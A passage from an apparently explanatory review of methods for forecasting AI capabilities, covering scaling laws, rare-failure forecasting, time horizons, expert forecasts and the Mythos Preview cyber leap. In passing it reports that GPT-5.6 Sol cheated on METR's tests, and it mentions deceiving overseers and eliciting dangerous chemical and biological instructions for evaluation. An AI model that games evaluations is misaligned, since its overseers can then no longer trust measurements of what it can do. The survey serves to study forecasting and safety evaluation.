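Patel and colleagues looked for a better signal in worked solutions. They ran an expert's solution through each model and recorded measures at each token, such as how often the expert's next token was among the model's top choices and how uncertain the model was. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict the right next step when given the earlier ones. A weighted combination of 80 such measures ranked the 18 models with a correlation of 0.81 on tests not used to choose the weights.

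They then used data from the first eighteenth of the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, to predict its final scores on ten easier tests. The best single measure for each test, chosen using early checkpoints only, missed by 2.4 percentage points on average. A curve based on the loss missed by 5.9 points, and an S-shaped curve fitted to the amount of training, following a 2024 study by Owen, missed by 5.5.

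Prediction errors on individual tests varied widely. On HellaSwag, the loss-based curve fitted the early checkpoints well, with an R² above 0.9, but missed the final score by 9 points, while the new measure missed by 0.3. On OpenBookQA, a science test, the new measure missed by 7 points and the S-shaped curve was almost exactly right. A good early fit therefore did not show which method would best predict a test's final score. These results come from one model's training run, and Patel and colleagues did not try to extrapolate accuracy on the hard reasoning tests.

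In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to extend accuracy curves instead of using a fixed formula. It learned from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested on 66 tasks. Given the first 20% of a new run, it predicted the remaining scores with an average error of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped curve fitted to the loss. It was also more accurate than that curve on unfamiliar models with up to 12 billion parameters and on tasks left out of its training.

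In this comparison, Hu and colleagues gave the S-shaped curve the true future loss at every checkpoint, so none of its error came from predicting the loss. It still did worse than a network without that information, which is some of the clearest evidence that the difficulty lies in predicting the score from the loss. About 90% of the improvement came from a flexible predictor that took the accuracy at earlier checkpoints as input, and the rest came from the losses on individual tokens. Adding the average loss did not help.

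Before an ability appears, its accuracy history is flat, so the network's most valuable input would contain very little information. The network gives a range for each prediction, and its 80% ranges contained 77.6% of the actual scores, close to the intended share. But that figure pools thousands of mostly gradual changes. If one curve in fifty jumped and the ranges missed every jump, the overall figure would fall by at most two points.

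### Held-out models and future models

In all these extrapolation tests, the researchers already had the larger or later model's scores when they judged their methods. They kept those scores out of the fit, which is a fair way to test a formula, but they could still choose the tasks, the formula and the runs to include while knowing how similar curves had turned out.

Such choices can greatly affect a forecast's accuracy. Gadre and colleagues report that leaving one 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the second fit raised the prediction error on the RedPajama average from 0.05% to 10.6%. They could tell which fit was better because they had results from the 6.9-billion-parameter model. A developer deciding whether to train that model would have had two forecasts and no result to compare them with. Similarly, Lourie, Hu and Cho could call a task predictable or a breakthrough because they had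 the whole curve.

The held-out models were also closely related to the models used for fitting, and usually shared their training data. A company's next model may have new data, a new design and much more reinforcement learning after pretraining, and each of these can change the relation between loss and score. Gadre and colleagues did not study training after pretraining. The average misses of 2 or 3 percentage points in these studies are therefore best read as the accuracy possible when little changes except the amount of training, on tasks where the models have already started to improve.

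## Methods for forecasting abilities that current models barely show

A developer whose models nearly always fail a task has no curve of past scores to extend. Researchers get around this by having a model attempt the task so many times that it occasionally succeeds, training a weak model on the task until it starts to succeed, or using data from other developers' models. These methods provide the best evidence that people can predict abilities. But most of the tests, again, used larger models that already existed, and only a few predictions came before anyone could know the result.

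### GPT-4's coding score

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known prediction of this kind. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems scored by running the code. It registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training, using only information available before training began, and based them on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

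The method uses pass rates, so a model gets some credit for a problem it solves once in a thousand attempts. OpenAI found that

−average of log(pass rate) ≈ α · C^(−k)

where C is training compute, α and k are constants fitted to the smaller models, and the average runs over a group of problems. The logarithm makes small gains by weak models visible.

OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published the chart for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate, and reported that predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

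The 15 hardest problems were not in any group. OpenAI could not estimate very low pass rates, so it used the formula only for problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. The prediction is therefore no evidence about skills that small models lack, though it is strong evidence about skills they already show occasionally. It is also hard to reproduce because, as *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* notes, OpenAI did not disclose the full method.

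The same report gives an example of a capability that OpenAI considered hard to predict. The Hindsight Neglect task tests whether a model can judge if a bet was worth taking. If someone pays $50 for a 5% chance of winning $100 and happens to win, the bet was still a bad one. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the worked examples in the prompt include only good bets that won and bad bets that lost, so a model can wrongly learn that a winning bet is a good bet. Models did worse on this test as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the earlier scores would have predicted a further decline, even if those scores had been measured more precisely.

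### Sampling until an attempt passes

Later in 2023, Hu, Liu and colleagues published an open version of the approach in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. Their procedure, PassUntil, has a model attempt a problem repeatedly until it passes once or twice, then divides passes by attempts to estimate the pass rate. They stopped at 100,000 attempts, so they could measure pass rates as low as about one in 100,000.

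To extend these rates to larger models, they derived a formula from the scaling law for loss. Since every token must be right, the logarithm of the chance of a correct answer is minus the sum of the per-token losses. If each of those losses falls towards zero as the same power of model size N, then

pass rate ≈ exp(−c · N^(−α))

which has the same form as OpenAI's formula. Suppose a model passes 0.01% of the time and one twice as large passes 0.1%. The formula then predicts about 0.6%, 2% and 5% for the next three doublings.

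Hu and colleagues trained two series of models on different data, and used the models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the pass rate of the largest, which had 2.4 billion. They fitted the formula once to each test's average and once to each problem separately. In the second version, they used the loss on the correct answer to fill in for problems that the small models almost never solved.

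| Test | Actual pass rate | Predicted from the average | Predicted problem by problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emojis), second series | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The paper's abstract highlights the first row, where the error was only 0.05% of the true value. On Emoji Movie, the same method's prediction was 19% too high. All four predictions are good, considering how rarely the models passed, but they extrapolated only a short way. Each model trained on text in proportion to its size, so the largest used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the next largest. Hu and colleagues also trained the whole series before making the predictions, so this was a test on a held-out model. The largest model still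 failed most of the time, so the experiment did not follow any ability to reliable success.

The method needs tasks on which guessing almost never works and an automatic way to check answers. On a four-option test, random guessing gets about a quarter of the answers right, which hides any small improvement.

Some abilities did not follow the formula. Hu and colleagues tested models on eight tasks that require picking up an odd pattern from a few examples in the prompt. On five, improvement sped up as models grew, so a forecast from the smaller models would have been too low. On the other three, the smallest models never passed in 100,000 attempts.

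Hu and colleagues proved that a chain of reasoning steps cannot explain this acceleration. If each step follows the formula, the easy steps improve first and progress then slows because the hardest step limits it. They suggest that a network may contain several mechanisms that can each solve the task, and that the best one at any given size determines the score. Suppose one mechanism succeeds 0.7% of the time and another 0.0006%, but the second improves much faster with size (α of 1 instead of 0.25). In a model ten times as large, the first would succeed 6% of the time and the second 30%. Someone measuring the small model would see almost only the first mechanism's successes and predict 6%. A two-mechanism formula fit the five curves better, but they fitted it afterwards and describe their check as superficial.

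### Rare failures among many queries

Small probabilities can also help a developer forecast how a finished model will behave once many people use it. A developer may test a thousand prompts before release, while users send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the worst result in a large set of queries from a much smaller set in which nothing had gone wrong. Their forecasts cover more queries to the same model, but not queries to a more capable one.

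They start by measuring each test query's elicitation probability p, which is the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert this into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and look at the highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws, shows that under fairly general conditions the top end of a distribution takes one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the shape called Gumbel, for which

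log(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The method fits a straight line to the ten highest scores and extends it. Its forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is the score on that line that one query in 100,000 should exceed.

Suppose the worst of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the line rises by half a point of ψ for every tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have a probability of about 1.5%, and the worst of 100,000 about 8%. A developer who only counted harmful responses in the test would probably see none.

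To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all asking for instructions. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true worst probability 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did worse. Its forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error for safety, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

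Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole responses and checked them for a telltale keyword, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether at least one query would succeed on more than half of attempts.

The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source, but its forecasts may fail even when they do. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to real user prompts flagged as toxic and forecast how likely a response was to begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested. They explain that a type of prompt can be too rare to appear in the test set but common enough to appear in use. If one prompt in 10,000 is of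 an unusual type that the model handles badly, a test of 1,000 prompts will probably include none, while a million prompts from users will include about a hundred. The straight line is then fitted only to ordinary prompts, and a better fitting method cannot recover the missing information.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the models themselves to fail in ways that are easier to foresee. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, and trained the model so that the forecast from the test set would match the results on the deployment set, without raising any prompt's risk. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut it by a median factor of 3.3 for a small model. A developer could in principle train a model this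 way, but so far the evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters.

Other recent work measures small probabilities directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling from a version of a model altered to give harmful answers more often, then correcting for the difference. With 500 samples, this method can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts trigger extreme resource consumption in twelve models, including two frontier systems. Both methods could supply better starting data for a forecast, but neither predicts what a later model will do.

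### Training weak models on the task

When sampling yields nothing useful, a researcher can try to bring the ability out early by finetuning the model on the task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that finetuned models began to do better than chance at a higher pretraining loss, when the underlying model was weaker, than models given only a few examples in a prompt. Finetuning on more examples made this happen earlier.

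The forecast reverses this relation. The researchers took checkpoints from the training of a 3-billion-parameter model, nearly all of them close to chance on the task, and finetuned copies of each on different numbers of examples. They described performance with a line that stays flat until the pretraining loss L falls to a turning point E and then rises:

performance = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

The turning point, the loss at which a model starts to succeed, depends on the number of finetuning examples D as E(D) = k · (log D)^α + c, where k, α and c are fitted constants. Reducing D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the turning point expected without finetuning.

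Snell and colleagues tested this on four benchmarks using larger models from the same family, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. All four predictions came within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the true turning point. To find out how early the method could have worked, they removed the most advanced of the small checkpoints one after another until the predictions failed:

| Benchmark | Warning, as a multiple of compute |
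|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 3.9 |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 |

These are real gains, because the method works where extending the ordinary scores would give a flat line. It also works on multiple-choice tests, where PassUntil fails. But the larger models already existed and each ability did appear, so the results can't show how often the method gives false alarms. On GSM8K, one prediction failed between two that succeeded, so the exact multiples are uncertain.

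Snell and colleagues made one forecast without knowing the outcome. The three Llama 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. After finetuning the models on subsets of APPS, the researchers predicted that a Llama 2 model would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this without a much larger model trained on the same data. The predicted turning point was only about 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter model. An error of 0.1 nats, which counted as a success in the earlier tests, would change the predicted size by a factor of roughly three.

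The researchers don't know why finetuning shifts the turning point. It may speed up a change inside the network or bring out an ability the network already had. They also warn that the method may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills in one task.

### Pooling many developers' models

Most developers release only a few sizes of each model, so a chart of one family can jump from failure to success with nothing in between. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, filled the gaps by combining results from 77 public models in 21 families. Compute alone is a poor scale for comparing these models, because some families perform much better than others with the same compute.

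They built a common scale from eight standard benchmarks. Models that do well on one tend to do well on the rest, and three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation. The first number is roughly general ability, and the other two emphasise reasoning and programming. Within each family, the first number rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The researchers then predicted accuracy on a new task with an S-shaped curve:

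accuracy ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−(β · S + α)))

where S stands for a model's three numbers, and β and α are fitted to the weaker models.

They tried this on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. With dozens of models on the chart, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth curves. For the two language tasks, they fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and accurately predicted the results of 30 stronger ones. The weaker models often scored only slightly above chance. In a separate test, the method used results from models that did much worse than GPT-4 to predict GPT-4's scores on two collections of agent tasks.

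Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them four months later. By September they had collected 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions for the emergent tasks held up. This is one of the few tests in which the formula was fixed before the models were available.

But the formula needs each new model's scores on the standard benchmarks, which nobody has until the model exists. The researchers had predicted in advance how those scores would relate to performance on subtraction or Persian, but not how good the next Llama would be. To forecast an untrained model, a developer would first have to predict its three numbers from compute, and how compute relates to those numbers varies by model family. The method is already useful for estimating a new model's score on an expensive test from its scores on cheap ones.

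### Reinforcement learning when successes are common

Much of the recent progress in language models comes from reinforcement learning after pretraining, and researchers have begun to fit curves to that too. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on the question. They described the pass rate R after compute C as

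R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where R₀ is the starting pass rate, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which half the gain has come, and B the steepness.

In the largest test, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems, fitted a curve to its pass rate over the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and continued training to 100,000. The pass rate followed the curve closely. The same was true of a larger model when they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and continued to 45,000. In a smaller experiment, three repeated runs gave estimates of the curve's ceiling that agreed to within about 0.02. Developers can use such curves to choose between training methods, since some methods that look better early on have a lower ceiling.

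The forecasts extended to two to three times the compute already used and predicted performance on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. The researchers left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run because including them made the fits less stable, so the curve covered only training in which the model was already earning rewards regularly.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on a wider range of tasks. It compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which Meta had used for its Muse Spark model. Over the first 200 training steps, the two were often nearly indistinguishable. In runs extended to 350 steps, a model trained only on maths followed the straight line more closely, while one trained on maths and code levelled off in line with the S-shaped curve. Both formulas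 forecast maths performance well up to about twice the compute, but their forecasts for coding and planning were less reliable.

They also found that sampling a model many times before reinforcement learning does not reliably predict what it can do afterwards. Training often raised the success rate on a single attempt but reduced the number of problems solved within 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a planning task where the original model rarely succeeded, the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. On one programming benchmark, adding coding problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change.

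### Reinforcement learning when every attempt fails

If every attempt fails, reinforcement learning has no successful attempts to reinforce. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *RL Grokking Recipe* using Manufactoria, a puzzle game about building factories that sort robots by their coloured tapes. They invented a programming language for the puzzles so that no model could have seen solutions written in it. A model with 4 billion parameters failed every problem in one family, even with 128 attempts at each, and still failed them all after ordinary reinforcement learning.

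The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, still almost never writing a fully correct program. When the researchers went back to rewarding only fully correct programs, the pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps and then jumped to nearly 100%.

An observer might have had some warning by tracking whether successes were becoming more common. The model made 768 attempts at each step, so even a pass rate of 0.1% would probably have produced at least one success in any two steps. Sun and colleagues did not report such a forecast, and before the partial-credit training there were no successes to track.

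The same method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the model never wrote a correct program. In another experiment, the researchers replaced partial credit with practice on easier puzzles. The model almost completely mastered the original task after practising on puzzles about matching colour patterns, but not after practising on puzzles of similar difficulty that treated the colours as binary digits. The researchers attribute this difference to how closely the practice puzzles resembled the target, but they arrived at that explanation after seeing the results.

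Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, report a similar result for finding paths through a graph. Several more sophisticated training methods all failed when the model never produced a correct answer, but adding easier examples to the training data let it eventually solve the hard problems. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) models such jumps mathematically, in a simplified setting where a network trains on tasks of mixed length. When each length is much harder than the one before, the network masters short tasks first, then gets almost no reward on the next length for a long time before it improves rapidly. Until then, most of its rewards come from lucky guesses, which improve it little.

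A model with a pass rate of zero may therefore never learn the task, or it may master it within a few hundred training steps once the developer changes the reward or adds the right practice problems. A forecaster cannot tell which will happen from the current pass rate alone, because the outcome depends partly on training decisions that nobody has made yet.

### What the forecaster must already have

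All the successful forecasts concerned a task that someone had named beforehand and could already test. For most of these tasks, a computer could grade thousands of attempts. The researchers could also measure some trace of success in existing models or produce it by finetuning. How far ahead they could forecast seems to depend on how strong that trace was. OpenAI forecast across a thousandfold increase in compute on problems that its small models sometimes solved, while Snell and colleagues forecast across a two- to fourfold increase from models that were still close to chance. The tasks and methods differ too much for a precise comparison, and the share of tasks that scale smoothly at all is uncertain.

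Breaking into a practice network can meet these conditions, since a program can check whether the model got in, and testers can measure partial progress. Deceiving an attentive overseer and helping with a biological weapon are much harder to test. The methods that bring out a trace of success are also risky for such abilities, because a developer would have to finetune a model on examples of the dangerous behaviour or build a version that shows it more often. Schwarzer and Niekum preferred extrapolation partly because deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test.

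## Forecasts of frontier models compared with what happened

Researchers judged most of those methods on models that already existed. Forecasters have also made predictions about the best commercial models before anyone had built them, and many of these predictions can now be scored. Forecasters usually specify a date instead of an amount of compute. That makes their predictions more useful to a government but harder to get right, because they have to guess how much companies will spend and what new methods they will find.

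### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI and biology, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The organisers now know the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions. Four of those 38 were about how well AI would do in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability each group assigned to the actual result.

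| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A good forecaster will sometimes be this surprised, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about one time in 43. But both groups gave each of the four results less than even odds, and the superforecasters averaged 9.7%. The four misses are weaker evidence than four unrelated ones would be, because faster general progress in AI would raise all the scores together. The forecasters also expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture by 2024 than the world got, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology.

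Three of the four questions were about benchmark scores, which forecasters could extrapolate from earlier results. Over all 38 questions, neither individual forecasters nor the median of everyone's forecasts beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the number of questions about rare events or slowly changing quantities, on which such a rule is hard to beat. The rule's overall performance doesn't show that it would have predicted the olympiad result.

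### Predictions for the end of 2025

Forecasters did better over a single year. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to predict end-of-year scores on five benchmarks, and 421 took part. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, analysed the results with the AI Digest and another forecasting group. OpenAI's o3 model raised several of the starting scores as the survey was starting, so the table gives the later figures where available.

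| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

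On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 points, compared with 30 for a prediction of no change. These forecasts were useful, even though the forecasters had no formula linking compute to scores. The forecasters were self-selected, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the comparison with 2022 is weak evidence of who forecasts best.

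The largest error was on Cybench, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI suggests two causes, based on reasons some participants gave. Some called the benchmark hard without extrapolating from its past scores, and others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking. Forecasting a published score therefore involves predicting what companies will choose to publish as well as how fast models will improve.

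The survey also included questions on whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns its models, which are closer than benchmarks to measuring the abilities that worry regulators. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would have earned. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, but the contrast with the benchmark forecasts is large. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category that April.

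On weapons, many participants argued that models would struggle to devise a truly new kind of threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But OpenAI's definition also covered substantial help to someone with only basic training, and forecasters underestimated how soon models would provide it.

In a 2025 study of biological risk by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts predicted that models would reach a threshold in virology years later than models actually did. Epoch AI notes that superforecasters and biology experts both drastically underestimated how much help models could give. Forecasters who misjudge what current models can do will probably misdate the next step too, even if they understand the trend well. Testing current models would correct that error sooner than a better extrapolation would.

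### Two measures of general progress

Forecasters who extrapolate trends often use METR's time horizons or the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both combine many tasks, so their trends are much smoother than those of most single tests.

To calculate a time horizon, METR first estimates how long each of its tasks takes a human expert, usually by paying people to do it and averaging the times of those who succeed. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

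p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which that chance is one half), and β sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h.

A model with a two-hour horizon can still fail some two-hour tasks, and the two hours are how long a task takes a person, not the model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most paid work.

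The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. In a companion index for mathematics, built on the same scale, Epoch AI models the chance that model i answers question j correctly as

σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

where σ is the standard S-shaped curve, θᵢ the model's ability, bⱼ the question's difficulty, and aⱼ how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Harder questions extend the scale once models have mastered the easier ones. On the general index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 scores 130 and GPT-5 from August 2025 scores 150.

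Both measures have followed fairly straight lines for long periods (on a logarithmic scale for time horizons), but the lines became steeper with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best non-reasoning models gained about 6 points a year on the index, and the best reasoning models about 14. Time horizons doubled roughly every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026). More recently they have doubled about every four months.

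Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had really accelerated or only appeared to because of the choice of curve. Its researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and scored them on the later part, then added another data point and repeated the test. On the general index, time horizons and the maths index, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models had jumped ahead once and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A fourth measure, based on the coding test WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have probably not trained models for that setting.

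The pair of lines that best fits the scores depends on knowing which models are reasoning models, and nobody outside the companies could have built that into a forecast in mid-2024. Extending the line for non-reasoning models to November 2026 gives a score of about 146. The actual record that month was 174, and gaining those 28 points at the earlier pace would have taken more than four years. Epoch AI fitted the line for non-reasoning models afterwards, but someone using the record as it stood in June 2024 would have drawn one at least as flat.

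The steeper line has since passed its own test, but only narrowly. Using scores available on 1 September 2026, Epoch AI projected that a model setting a new record on 12 November would score 168.0, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1. On 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, just inside the interval and about five months ahead of the central line. Small revisions could move it outside the interval. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a change in how Epoch AI calculates the index, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had 161.1 points in the September data and 162 in a later comparison.

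One high score could be due to chance, or the slope could have changed again. Some evidence suggests that it has, at least at Anthropic. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR examined the company's own version of the index and found that progress had sped up 1.9-fold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives METR's broader estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration, but has no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't check much of this because, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found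 most informative.

### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher now at METR who came third in the survey for 2025, forecast the longest 50% time horizon of any model at the end of the year. The longest so far was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. From then, a seven-month doubling time would give about 18 hours by the end of 2026, and a four-month doubling time about 49. Cotra wasn't sure whether the faster pace would last. Her median forecast was 24 hours, and she put a 60% chance on a figure between about 15 and 40.

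Three weeks later Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. On 5 March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

The estimate for Opus 4.6 was too uncertain to justify such a large change on its own, since its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra relied more on the individual results. The model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks that take people over eight hours, and agents elsewhere had completed some very well-specified software projects that would take a person weeks or months. In the same Planned Obsolescence post, she wrote that "I don't see any solid trend we can extrapolate" to rule out AI research being automated soon, though she gave it only about a 10% chance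 of happening that year.

By late November, the best available figure lay between Cotra's two guesses. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is at the top of Cotra's January range and well short of the 100 hours in her March correction. If the figure holds, the January forecast was too low by less than one doubling, and the March correction was too high by more than one. The year isn't quite over, though, and METR has changed its tasks since January, so neither forecast can be scored definitively.

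Time horizons have become almost as hard to measure as to forecast. When METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that spring, it could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that just 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. The human times are also often estimates. In January, METR had measured them for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. It later failed to produce a reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on the tests.

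*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published for METR on 20 November, used much longer and more open-ended tasks. These revealed a weakness that the older tasks could not have shown. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Forecasters can extend a trend only as far as capabilities can still be measured, and for one of the newest models, Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) based its pre-release judgement mainly on a single optimisation task and on information from Anthropic.

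### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, described a "striking leap" in cyber skills. Without human help, the model could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working code to exploit them. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws first.

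Anthropic attributed these skills to general improvements in the model, which makes the case a good test of whether smooth general progress gives warning of a particular dangerous ability. In Anthropic's tests on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview often turned flaws into working exploits, which the company's previous best model, Opus 4.6, had rarely done.

An exploit either works or fails, so part of this leap could come from all-or-nothing scoring, as in the arithmetic tests that Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed. But the model's scores also jumped on tests that give partial credit. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, using the same method as the general index. Much of the rise in this index came from four of the benchmarks. One awards points for each stage a model reaches towards a full exploit, and another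 counts the steps it completes in an attack on a simulated network.

On this cyber index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the straight line that models had followed since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Anyone extending the line would have expected a model with Mythos Preview's score around November 2026. A software company that relied on that forecast and planned to strengthen its defences by the autumn would have lost all the preparation time it was counting on.

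The general index would have given no better warning. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 on it, when the trend for record-setting models was 160.1. So a model could be slightly behind the trend in general ability while being ahead in cyber skills.

Anthropic itself had some notice. Early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable in general. On 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, the company began a 24-hour safety review, the first it had held before letting staff use an early version of a model widely. The system card also reports that the model's overall gains were above Anthropic's previous trend. These signs came from the model while it was in training, and the company's account of its release decision mentions no earlier forecast of the cyber skills.

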